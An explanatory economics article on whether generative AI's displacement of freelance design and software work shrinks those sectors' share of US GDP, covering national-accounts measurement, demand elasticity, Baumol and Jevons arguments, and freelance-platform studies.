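# Does AI displacement of software and design work reduce those sectors' share of economic output?

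## What are the software and design sectors, and how is their share of output measured?

Generative AI systems produce code, images and text from written requests. They now do some of the work that businesses used to buy from freelance designers, small development shops and IT service firms. For example, a restaurant owner who once paid a designer for a logo can get a passable one from a chatbot in a minute. This is usually called displacement, meaning that AI does tasks people were previously paid to do. Displacement can happen while total spending on design and software holds steady or grows.

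The software and design industries' share of the economy is measured using the national accounts, the statistics governments use to compute gross domestic product (GDP). Whether AI displacement reduces that share depends partly on factors that have little to do with how good the AI is, such as which businesses count as "design" and what happens to prices. The United States is the main case here because it publishes the most detailed figures.

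### One studio's accounts

Suppose a design studio with four employees bills its clients $500,000 in a year. During that year it buys and uses up $100,000 of goods and services from other businesses: $45,000 of office rent, $30,000 of work from a freelance illustrator, $15,000 of software subscriptions, and $10,000 of printing, electricity and similar items. These purchases are its intermediate inputs. The studio's value added, which is its contribution to GDP, is its sales minus these inputs, or $400,000.

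The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) makes the same subtraction for whole industries, and the value added of all industries adds up to GDP. The subtraction prevents double counting. If a bakery chain pays the studio $5,000 for a logo, that money is part of the studio's sales, and the bakery then has to recover it in the price of its bread, so adding up everybody's sales would count it twice. BEA also publishes gross output, which includes this double counting and is larger than GDP for the whole country.

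The $400,000 can also be measured as income. Value added consists of employees' compensation, taxes on production less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, according to the notes to *Value Added by Industry* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The surplus is roughly what the owners have left before interest and depreciation. If the studio pays its staff $330,000 and the city $5,000 in property and licence taxes, the surplus is $65,000. Because value added includes both pay and surplus, it is an unreliable guide to how designers are faring. If the studio dismisses a designer and keeps billing the same amount, the salary becomes surplus and value added stays at $400,000.

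An industry's output share is its value added divided by GDP, both in current prices. The share falls whenever the industry's value added grows more slowly than GDP, so it can fall even while the industry is growing.

### Why the share uses current prices

Suppose the studio completes 100 projects in each of two years and raises its average fee from $5,000 to $5,200. Its sales rise 4 percent although it did no more work. To remove the effect of the price increase, statisticians divide sales by a deflator, a price index that is 1.00 in the first year and 1.04 in the second. The result, called the volume of output or real output, is $500,000 in both years. They also deflate the studio's purchases, using other price indexes, to calculate the volume of its value added.

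Volumes are suitable for measuring how much an economy produces, but not for calculating shares, because sector volumes do not add up to the total. US volumes are in "chained" dollars. BEA calculates growth between two neighbouring years once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, takes the geometric mean of the two, and links these yearly growth rates into a chain extending from a reference year, currently 2017.

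A simple example shows the problem. An economy produces 100 designs and 100 loaves of bread, each selling for $1, so GDP is $200. The next year, the price of a design halves and clients buy twice as many, while bread's price and quantity stay the same. Spending on each product is still $100, so design's share is 50 percent in both years. Real growth is 50 percent at the first year's prices (from $200 to $300) and 33 percent at the second year's (from $150 to $200). The geometric mean is about 41 percent, so real GDP in first-year dollars is about $283. But real design output is $200 and real bread output is $100, for a total of $300. Design is therefore 71 percent of real GDP and bread is 35 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent.

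Calculating the computer systems design industry's share of GDP from chained-dollar figures produces a large error. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for the industry, which includes custom programming, puts its value added at $522.2 billion in 2024, or 1.8 percent of a GDP of a little over $29 trillion. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series puts it at $648.2 billion in chained 2017 dollars, which is higher because the industry's measured prices have fallen since 2017. Prices in general have risen by about a quarter, so real GDP is lower than current-price GDP, at about $23.3 trillion. Dividing the chained figure by real GDP gives 2.8 percent, which overstates the industry's share by about half.

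### Which businesses count

The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) gives each workplace a code for its main activity, and BEA's industry groups generally follow it. Most software and design work falls under a few codes.

Computer systems design and related services (code 5415) covers businesses that write, install or run software for particular clients. This includes custom programming and most of what IT service firms sell. Companies that sell one program to many customers are software publishers. BEA's tables group them with newspaper and book publishers under code 511 because, according to the notes to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for publishing in metropolitan areas, creating a copyrighted product and bringing it to market is the same kind of activity whether the product is a novel or a spreadsheet program. Specialized design services (code 5414) includes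 graphic, interior, industrial and fashion design.

Of the software and design industries, only computer systems design has its own line in the main GDP-by-industry tables. DBnomics' *Components of Value Added by Industry*, a copy of one of those tables, lists software publishers under "publishing industries, except internet (includes software)". Design is not listed by name. BEA includes it in "miscellaneous professional, scientific, and technical services", which FRED identifies as codes 5412 to 5414 and 5416 to 5419. That group also includes accountants, architects, engineers, management consultants, research laboratories and advertising agencies.

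BEA also publishes more detailed annual tables, called the "underlying detail". *The 2020 Annual Update of the Industry Economic Accounts* (2020) describes them as covering 138 industries, compared with 71 in the quarterly tables. Software publishers have their own line in the detailed tables, but specialized design still does not. *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), one of these tables, combines it with "other professional, scientific, and technical services", a NAICS category that includes photographers, translators, market researchers and veterinary practices. According to a note under the table, the detailed estimates are of significantly lower quality than the aggregates. In 2025, BEA discontinued the tables that split the detailed estimates between pay and surplus (BEA, 2025). Specialized design has its own line only in the benchmark input-output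 tables, which appear about every five years, too rarely to be of much use for tracking the effects of a technology that changes from month to month.

| Industry | Where the US tables show it | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design (5415) | Own line, quarterly and annual | $522.2 billion in 2024, 1.8% of GDP |
| Software publishing | Inside publishing (511); own line only in the underlying detail | Publishing: $442.7 billion in 2024, 1.5% of GDP. Software publishers alone: 1.2% in 2023 |
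| Specialized design (5414) | Inside miscellaneous professional services; no annual line of its own | Wider group: $1,445.1 billion in 2024, about 5% of GDP. Design with other professional services: 0.7% in 2023 |

The publishing total, from FRED, is a reasonable proxy for software because newspapers, books and periodicals made up only 0.2 percent of GDP in 2023. All the 2024 dollar figures date from September 2025. BEA (2026) replaced them on 30 September 2026 with an update that added 2025 and reopened every year back to 2021 for revision, so the current tables will differ somewhat.

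The 0.7 percent is an upper limit for design, whose actual share is probably much lower. Data USA's *Specialized design services*, a profile compiled from government statistics, lists 275,488 workers in the industry in 2024 and an average wage of $74,535. Multiplying the two gives total pay of about $20 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP. Surplus would add to that, but probably not enough to bring the total near 0.7 percent. Because the table rounds to a tenth of a percent, half of the design industry could disappear without changing the printed figure.

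### Developers and designers outside "their" industries

Each workplace has a NAICS industry code that covers everyone who works there, so a bank's developers count in banking, a carmaker's designers in manufacturing, and a software company's accountants in software. The design industry also includes a mix of occupations. Of the workers in the Data USA profile, 56,935 were graphic designers, 51,662 were interior designers and 48,209 were "other designers", while more than two-fifths did something else. Graphic designers, whose work image generators most obviously imitate, made up about a fifth of the total.

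So a sector's share and the fate of the people in the occupation can move apart. If a bank closes its in-house software team and an IT firm hires the same people to write the same code, computer systems design grows and no developer is better or worse off. If the bank ends the contract and has its own staff do the job with an AI tool, the industry shrinks, and the bank's developers may be busier than before. (How the accounts value software that a bank's staff write for the bank is a matter of separate rules about investment.)

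Pay also makes up a much larger share of value added in computer systems design than in publishing. Employees in computer systems design received $445.2 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Compensation of employees* series, or about 85 percent of the industry's value added. The corresponding figure for publishing is $184.2 billion, or about 42 percent. If a software publisher lays off a tenth of its developers but keeps its subscribers, the output share does not change. But when an IT contractor's clients pay by the hour, fewer hours mean smaller bills. Displacement would therefore probably affect the output of custom programming sooner than that of software publishing, even if developers in both lost work at the same rate.

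### Where freelancers appear

Most US freelancers run a nonemployer business, meaning one with no paid employees. The Census Bureau counts these businesses from tax records and adds up their receipts by industry, but receipts are sales, so they overstate value added. The studio's illustrator, who earned $30,000 and spent perhaps $3,000 on software and supplies, contributes $27,000 of value added. The GDP accounts record this as a sole proprietor's income, which is part of gross operating surplus, and not as wages. The industry it is assigned to depends on the business code the illustrator picks on the tax form.

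Freelance income reaches the accounts late. BEA announced in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) that the September update would use 2023 tax returns for sole proprietorships and partnerships, and that even preliminary 2024 data from the tax authority would not be available. BEA therefore has to estimate what freelancers earned in 2024 and 2025 from other indicators. If freelance incomes fell relative to the rest of the industry in those years, which are the years of most interest here, the first published figures could easily miss it.

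Payroll surveys leave out freelancers. The monthly survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts people on employers' payrolls, so it doesn't capture a self-employed designer's loss of half their clients. A few other series do include freelancers. The BLS productivity figures in FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* cover unincorporated self-employed workers and unpaid family workers as well as employees.

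Comparing two BEA series gives a rough idea of how many people a payroll count misses. In 2007, computer systems design had 1.431 million people in FRED's *Persons engaged in production* series, which includes the self-employed, and 1.301 million in FRED's *Full-time equivalent employees* series. The gap of 130,000 is 9 percent of the larger number. The figure is old, and it includes self-employed people only if they spend most of their working hours on their own business, so a bank's developer who builds websites at weekends is not counted as a freelancer in either series.

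Freelancers abroad are missing because their work is imported. When an American firm hires an illustrator in Manila through an online labour marketplace (a platform such as Upwork or Fiverr, where clients hire by the task or the hour), the fee is not part of US value added, so US design output does not fall if an AI tool takes over the job.

### The question in testable form

Whether AI has reduced these sectors' share of output depends on whether value added in computer systems design, software publishing and specialized design has grown more slowly than GDP since generative AI came into wide use, and whether it would have done so without AI. The first part can be calculated for any sector whose value added is published separately. For example, if GDP grows by 5 percent in a year, value added in computer systems design must also grow by 5 percent, or about $26 billion, for the sector to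 keep its share.

The second half is harder because AI can affect both the numerator and the denominator of the share. Spending on data centres can raise GDP and so lower an industry's share even if it has lost no customers. AI can also add to the software industry's output, since some of the companies selling it are software companies. BEA's director, Arora (2026), points out that official statistics have no separate AI industry and that AI production is spread across sectors. One of the main ones is the information sector, which includes software publishing. AI could cause a loss in custom programming and a gain in software publishing that cancel out in a combined total, so it is better to test the industries separately. The share also has to be compared with what it would have been without AI. If computer systems design rose from 1.8 to 1.9 percent of GDP but would have reached 2.0 percent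 without AI, then AI would still have reduced its share.

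## When does cheaper work shrink a sector's share?

If AI makes a logo or a program cheaper to produce, clients pay less for each one and usually order more. The sector's revenue rises or falls depending on which change is larger. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

### The elasticity condition

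Suppose the elasticity has the same value, e, at every price. The quantity that clients buy is then k × p^(−e), where p is the price and k stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of clients and how much money they have. Spending is the price multiplied by the quantity:

spending = p × k × p^(−e) = k × p^(1 − e)

When e is below 1, the exponent is positive and spending falls with the price. When e is above 1, the exponent is negative and spending rises as the price falls. When e is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the price doesn't affect spending.

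The design studio in the earlier example completes 100 projects a year at $5,000 each. AI lets it and all its competitors cut their fees by 40 percent, to $3,000.

| Elasticity | Projects after the price cut | Sales | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | $387,000 | down about 23% |
| 1 | 167 | $500,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 215 | $645,000 | up about 29% |

The studio does more projects in every row, but it needs 67 percent more projects to keep its sales where they were. At an elasticity of 0.5, it gets only 29 percent more.

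The relevant elasticity is that of demand for the whole sector's work. A single studio that cuts its fee may see its sales rise sharply because it can take clients from its rivals, but the sector gains nothing when a client moves from one studio to another.

Going from sales to the share of output requires two more assumptions: value added stays the same fraction of sales, and demand would have kept pace with GDP if the sector's prices had moved in line with other prices. Under these assumptions, a fall in the sector's relative price lowers its share when e is below 1 and raises it when e is above 1. If demand would have outgrown GDP anyway, that growth can offset the loss of share when e is below 1. For example, suppose demand for custom software would have grown 30 percent more than GDP over some period, and AI cuts its relative price by 40 percent with e at 0.5. The share then ends almost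 exactly where it began.

### Estimates for software and design

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) estimates something close to e for software that businesses use as an asset. The estimate is based on how each input's share of costs changed as input prices changed, across nine industries in twelve countries. The elasticity of substitution between software and all other inputs, which measures how far businesses shift from one to the other when relative prices change, is 0.39. Because software is a small part of these businesses' costs, its price elasticity at a given level of output is almost the same. A 40 percent price cut would then reduce spending on software by about 27 percent.

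When they divided capital more finely, they got 0.58 for software, computers and communications equipment combined, and 0.68 for intangible assets other than software. The second group is their closest category to design. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) lists design as a form of intangible investment, along with research and marketing.

All three figures are below 1, which suggests a falling share, but none is a good estimate of how clients respond to cheaper commissioned work. The data cover 1998 to 2007 and 2011 to 2019, before generative AI, and leave out the information and communication industry. The prices are the yearly cost of using an asset, not a developer's quote for a job. The estimates also hold the buyer's output constant, so they miss any extra demand from a business that grows because its software got cheaper. According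 to the draft, the way national accounts treat cloud services probably makes such estimates too low.

The draft also simulates a 10 percent annual fall in the price of software, computers and communications equipment, compared with an average fall of 0.6 percent in its data for 2011 to 2019. In the simulation, their share of costs reaches zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. Their share falls because the elasticities are low, but it reaches zero partly because the equation subtracts the same number of percentage points for each percent fall in price, however small the share has become. With a constant elasticity between 0 and 1, the share would keep shrinking but never reach zero. In actual US data, the share of income going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017, with much of the rise inside the software-producing industries. That doesn't show that e is above 1, since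 k may have grown too.

### Why improving sectors can lose share

The idea that a sector's share can shrink because the sector becomes more productive goes back to the economist William Baumol. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into two kinds of activity. In manufacturing, output per hour rises steadily, and people who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how much labour went into it. In live music, the labour is the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences don't want that time reduced by playing the piece faster.

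Wages in the two activities have to rise roughly together in the long run, or the musicians would leave for the factory. If factory productivity and all wages rise by 2 percent a year, the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same while the labour cost of the quintet rises by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Air conditioners therefore keep getting cheaper relative to music. Baumol showed that with an elasticity of 1, the ratio of spending on the two stays constant. If people want the same mix of air conditioners and music whatever the prices, both spending and labour shift from air conditioners to music.

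Productivity in commissioned design and programming probably grew slowly for a long time, because each project took many skilled hours. But a client who buys a logo, like someone who buys an air conditioner, doesn't care how many hours it took to make, so AI can make productivity in this work grow quickly. If demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1), the sector then starts to lose share, whereas by Baumol's reasoning it would have gained share if its productivity had kept growing slowly.

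Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Balanced Growth with Structural Change*, turned the argument into a formula that applies both to a sector's share of jobs and to its share of output in current prices:

growth rate of the share = (1 − ε) × (average productivity growth − the sector's productivity growth)

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between different sectors' goods. Suppose productivity grows by 11 percent a year in one sector and by 1 percent on average across sectors. If ε is 0.5, the sector's share shrinks by 5 percent a year, which would take computer systems design from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 1.1 percent in ten years. If ε is 1.5, its share would grow to about 3 percent over the same period. The formula assumes that sectors sell only to consumers, but businesses buy most design and custom software, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

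The historical record for broad sectors fits inelastic demand. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found that US sectors with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, falling relative real output and a growing share of the economy from 1948 to 2001. Demand for a narrow service such as logo design could be more elastic, because it has closer substitutes than a sector as broad as manufacturing.

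Computers are a closer comparison to software and design work, and their share of income has both risen and fallen. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though businesses use far more computing power than they did then.

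### Demand that starts elastic and becomes inelastic

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, would expect a rise followed by a fall, because in his account the elasticity declines as a product gets cheaper. People have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is expensive, while curtains are worth it only when cloth is cheap. Most possible uses are not yet worth paying for when the price is high, but few remain for further price cuts to add once it is low.

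For example, suppose 1,000 small businesses would each buy one website, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $10,000. At a price of $8,000, 200 of them buy and the sellers' revenue is $1.6 million. At $5,000, 500 buy and revenue rises to $2.5 million. At $2,000, 800 buy, but revenue falls back to $1.6 million, and at $500 it is only $475,000. The elasticity is 4 at $8,000, 1 at $5,000 and 0.25 at $2,000. Price cuts therefore raise revenue until the price reaches $5,000, and further cuts reduce it.

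Bessen estimated elasticities for three American industries near the start and end of their histories:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The number of production workers in cotton and synthetic weaving then fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that decline.

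Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. He assumed that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve, and proved that the elasticity must then drop below 1 once the price is low enough. The eventual decline is therefore partly built into the method, though the resulting curves closely fit a century or more of consumption data. Bessen also cautions that AI will not necessarily enter markets with the same pattern.

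Demand for simple logos looks fairly inelastic, because a restaurant needs only one and a lower price won't make it want five. Demand for custom software looks less fully met, since many small firms run their business on spreadsheets because a program written for them would cost too much. These are impressions, though, and a large enough fall in price could take custom software past the turning point too.

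### Does the Jevons paradox apply?

People who expect AI to enlarge the software sector often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper steam power. By analogy, cheaper programming should create so much demand for software that programmers end up with more work.

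In the Jevons analogy, steam power corresponds to software and coal to programmers' hours. If a new engine halves the coal needed for a unit of steam power, total coal use rises only if people more than double their use of steam power, which requires a demand elasticity (e) above 1. Bessen derives the same condition for jobs. The Jevons paradox occurs when e is above 1, so citing it is not evidence that e is above 1 for software.

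Growth in the amount of software doesn't show that sales are holding up, though people tend to read it that way. When prices fall, the amount clients buy grows at every elasticity above zero, including in the first row of the studio table, where sales fall by 23 percent. To keep sales constant, clients must buy 67 percent more after a 40 percent price cut and ten times as much after a 90 percent cut. Counting lines of code can also overstate growth, if the number of finished programs that clients pay for grows less.

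The effect of cheaper production on the cotton industry changed over time. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, partly because population and incomes grew, so the industry needed more workers. At Bessen's price elasticity of demand for 1995, which was 0.02, a 40 percent price cut would have reduced spending on cotton cloth by 39 percent.

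### Clients who do the work themselves

The formula assumes that clients get their designs from the design sector, but AI also lets them make their own. A business decides whether to make something or buy it by comparing the full cost of each. Buying costs more than the supplier's fee, because the client also has to find a supplier, explain the job and check the result. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase used such extra costs to explain why firms do some work themselves instead of buying everything from outside.

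Suppose a restaurant owner's time is worth $40 an hour. A designer charges $500 for a logo, and hiring and briefing the designer takes the owner three hours, for a total of $620. Drawing the logo by hand would take the owner 20 hours, or $800, so the owner hires the designer. Then a $20 chatbot subscription lets the owner make an acceptable logo in two hours, for a total of $100. The designer also uses AI and cuts the fee by 40 percent to $300, which lowers the total cost of hiring to $420. The owner still makes the logo alone, and would do so even if the designer worked for free, because the three hours spent hiring and briefing would cost $120.

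Clients who leave reduce k in the formula. A 23 percent drop in demand at every price would cancel the gain from a 40 percent price cut when the elasticity is 1.5. The restaurant's AI fee is an intermediate input paid to a different industry, possibly software publishing.

Baumol expected amateurs to take over some services as professionals became too expensive, and warned that amateur work is often a poor substitute. With AI, amateurs take on more work because their own costs fall, but the quality problem remains. Mediocre work is acceptable in a restaurant's logo but not in a bank's payments system, and a small firm without developers may be unable to tell whether its AI-written program is safe. Clients are therefore more likely to take over simple design than complicated software, unless they already employ developers.

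AI could also lead companies to outsource more software work. If it helps a company write a clear specification and test the finished software, working with an outside developer gets cheaper, and the company may buy programs that its own staff used to write. The computer systems design sector's share of output would then rise.

### Savings kept as profit, and new kinds of work

AI can reduce a supplier's costs without reducing the client's price, especially when the supplier has few rivals or the client doesn't know how long the work now takes. A studio that dismisses a designer but charges the same fees has the same value added as before. If it instead passes on half of a 40 percent saving, its fees fall by 20 percent. Its revenue then falls by 11 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, or rises by 12 percent if it is 1.5. In either case, revenue changes less than it would if the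 studio passed on the full saving.

Savings on purchased work have to be measured across both the buyer and the seller. The four-person studio buys $30,000 of illustration from a freelancer, who contributes $27,000 of value added. If the studio replaces the freelancer with a $2,000 AI subscription and bills its clients the same, its own value added rises 7 percent, from $400,000 to $428,000, but the freelancer's $27,000 is lost. Together they had contributed $427,000, so value added in design hardly changes.

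AI also creates work that nobody paid for before, such as connecting a language model to a company's records or checking AI-written code for security holes. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), treats new tasks as one of the main influences on whether a technology adds or removes jobs, along with the response of demand and the extent of automation. New tasks raise k, but they add to the sector's share only if the sector's own businesses sell the work. New tasks are also the hardest part to forecast. Bessen notes that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably failed to anticipate major new applications.

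### Bottlenecks that AI does not relieve

Suppose a $100,000 software project consists of $40,000 of coding and $60,000 of other work, such as finding out what the client needs, testing, and training the staff who will use the program. If AI makes coding free, the project's cost falls by 40 percent. It can fall further only if the other work speeds up. Such bottlenecks limit how far the price falls, and therefore how much the sector's sales rise or fall.

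The client's business has bottlenecks too, and these make demand for software less elastic. A clinic with perfect scheduling software still needs nurses and examination rooms. Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links. In their model of production, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so a large amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If AI makes unlimited amounts of some tasks available, and those tasks previously accounted for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

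(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They apply this to the tasks that software now performs, taking software's share of GDP to be 2 percent. Unlimited software raises GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. In the same model, software's share of income falls to zero, because nobody pays much for something that is no longer scarce.

This is an extreme case, and the result depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based partly on studies of how easily businesses in general substitute between machines and workers, and did not estimate it for software. They also cite the falling income share of computers as support for a low value. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and economic growth to how seriously people take weak links. The main reason for doubt is that AI may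 also do the testing, the training and eventually some of the clinic's other work. Bontadini and colleagues, whose own estimates fit the weak-links view, acknowledge that AI could change how businesses combine tasks and push the elasticities above 1, which data from before generative AI can't rule out.

### Jobs and output share can move in opposite directions

In Bessen's basic model, a product's price equals its labour cost and wages are fixed, so jobs and spending rise and fall together. They change at different rates when the price falls by a smaller or larger percentage than the hours of work needed to make the product.

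Suppose AI halves the hours a design project takes, but studios cut their fees by only 20 percent. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, clients order 40 percent more projects and the sector's sales rise by 12 percent. Since each project takes half the time, total hours fall by 30 percent. If value added rises in line with sales and GDP grows by less than 12 percent, the sector's share of GDP rises even though there is less work for its designers.

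Total hours can rise while sales fall only if fees fall by a larger percentage than the hours per project. Suppose AI reduces the hours per project by 20 percent, fees fall by 40 percent, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.8. Clients order 50 percent more projects, so total hours rise by 20 percent and sales fall by 10 percent. Sales per hour fall by 25 percent, so designers or studio owners earn less. This could happen if AI lets many more people do acceptable design work and they compete for the same clients. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a case in which technology lowers wages by making expert skills available to more people.

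Weak links are one reason jobs can survive when AI takes over part of the work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

The table gives the direction each condition pushes a sector's output share when everything else stays the same.

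| Condition | Predicted effect on the sector's share |
|---|---|
| Prices fall and the elasticity is below 1 | Falls |
| Prices fall and the elasticity is 1 | No change |
| Prices fall and the elasticity is above 1 | Rises |
| Clients use AI to do the work themselves | Falls, and can outweigh an elasticity above 1 |
| Suppliers cut their payroll and keep their prices | No change; pay becomes surplus |
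| The sector's businesses sell new kinds of work | Rises |
| Bottlenecks remain in the supplier's work | Smaller change in either direction |
| Bottlenecks remain in the client's business | More likely to fall, because demand is less elastic |

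## Has generative AI reduced demand for freelance design and software work?

On the large freelance platforms, demand for simple design work has fallen since image generators and chatbots arrived. The evidence for software is mixed, with losses in web development and gains elsewhere. Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects because a client who hires by the job can stop hiring, whereas a company with its own designers has to lay somebody off. The platforms also record every post and contract, so researchers could measure changes within months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

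### The first studies

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. Suppose posts for logos fall from 1,000 to 900 a month after image generators arrive, while posts for video editing rise from 1,000 to 1,100. If logo posts would otherwise have grown as video editing posts did, the generators reduced logo posts by 18 percent (from 1,100 to 900), although the outright fall is 10 percent. Estimates from the early studies are relative, like the 18 percent, unless described as outright.

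In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) used 1.4 million posts on a large global platform from July 2021 to July 2023 to compare work that AI could plausibly automate with "manual-intensive" work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues break this down into falls of 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development and 10 percent for engineering. Posts for image creation, which includes graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by 17 percent after the release of image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2. The remaining posts for automation-prone work were more complex and offered higher pay, so the total pay on offer probably fell by less than the number of posts.

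Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. The three economists' Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, lists administrative services, video editing and data entry among the less affected occupations. After OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, designers, image editors and artists got 2.1 percent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 percent less, by the same comparison. Freelancers with good ratings and long work histories were not protected, and the most successful may have lost more than the rest.

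Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million freelance job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They called a skill substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert, complementary if the work still took an expert but the model could at least halve the expert's time, and unaffected if the model would save less time than that. Posts for substitutable skills, mostly writing and translation, fell by 7 percent, and by 25 percent relative to posts for unaffected skills, which were growing. The fall was concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks.

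The number of posts for complementary skills as a whole did not change significantly, but posts for machine learning rose by 24 percent and posts for AI chatbots nearly tripled. Posts asking for novices in complementary work fell by about 15 percent.

The steep rise in US interest rates in 2022 and cost-cutting at many technology companies when ChatGPT came out could also have caused these falls. But Hui and colleagues found similar losses in two different occupations after two AI releases seven months apart, and a general downturn would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts fell most in the kinds of work for which people were searching Google for ChatGPT. These findings make AI a more convincing explanation for the falls in writing and image work than in coding, where the downturn in technology spending would have hit hardest.

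Automation had the same effect on logo design before ChatGPT existed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe Lysyakov and Viswanathan's study of a website where designers compete in contests to make a client's logo. An automated logo generator quickly took over the simple contests after it appeared, and many lower-tier designers left. Higher-tier designers kept competing in the complex contests, which the generator affected less.

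### Why the estimates differ

The main reason is that each team put design and software in a different group.

| Study | What it counts | Software | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Affected: down 21% | Affected: down 17% |
| Hui and colleagues | Freelancers' jobs and earnings | Not in the affected groups | Affected: jobs down 2.1%, earnings down 5.2% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | Complementary: no significant change | Graphic design is in the comparison group |

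Teutloff and colleagues classified each skill by what ChatGPT could do at its release. It couldn't generate images, so they counted graphic design as unaffected, although clients could already use Midjourney and DALL-E 2. If those tools reduced design job posts, the comparison group grew more slowly than it would have without AI, and the true effect on writing and translation was larger than the estimated 25 percent. Because design was in the comparison group, the study also can't show whether design lost work.

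The number of job posts differs from the number of jobs because some clients post a job, dislike the offers and hire nobody. If the posts that disappeared were mostly small requests from clients who were less serious about hiring, posts fell by more than contracts did. Hui and colleagues had data only on freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023. Leaving out people who had given up and closed their accounts makes the losses look smaller.

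The 2 percent estimate in particular is too low because of how Hui and colleagues calculated it. Economists often use logarithms to estimate percentage changes, but zero has no logarithm and most freelancers get no job in most months, so the study used a similar function that accepts zeros, the inverse hyperbolic sine. When most values are zero, a change of 0.02 on that scale can correspond to a much larger percentage change in jobs. The study's separate estimates give a better idea of the fall. The chance that a writer got any new job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these estimates imply about 14 percent fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86), which is much closer to the falls in posts.

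The findings on software are harder to reconcile. Demirci and colleagues found a 21 percent fall in posts, while Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in a group that includes most programming. A third study, by Qiao and colleagues, covers May 2022 to October 2023. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, it found that freelance web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT's release, while translators completed fewer and earned less. Posts could have fallen while developers completed more tasks if the lost posts were small jobs that clients began doing themselves, or if developers with AI finished more work. The slump in technology spending could also explain part of the fall in posts. All these data end in 2023, before AI agents that write and test whole programs came into wide use.

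### What clients asked for in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork themselves. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. A language model sorted about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's own categories of work. They then calculated each category's share of all Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. These are the largest changes in software and design:

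| Category | Change in share of Upwork posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Web development | −1.98 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| Product design | +0.10 |
| Art and illustration | −0.14 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | −0.14 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |

Web development lost more share than any other category on the platform, but mobile development gained even more. The four software categories in the table together gained about half a percentage point, so web development alone would be a misleading measure of demand for programmers. Clients may be turning from websites, which AI tools now build well, to apps, which are harder to finish and publish.

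The five design categories also gained about half a percentage point, but only because of video and animation. US industry statistics group video production with film, not with specialized design. The other four categories together lost 0.86 points. Graphic design lost only 0.14 points from a share of about 10.5 percent. Art and illustration lost the same amount from a share of about 1.2 percent, a drop of more than a tenth. Web and mobile design, which covers the layout of sites and apps, also lost more than a tenth of its share.

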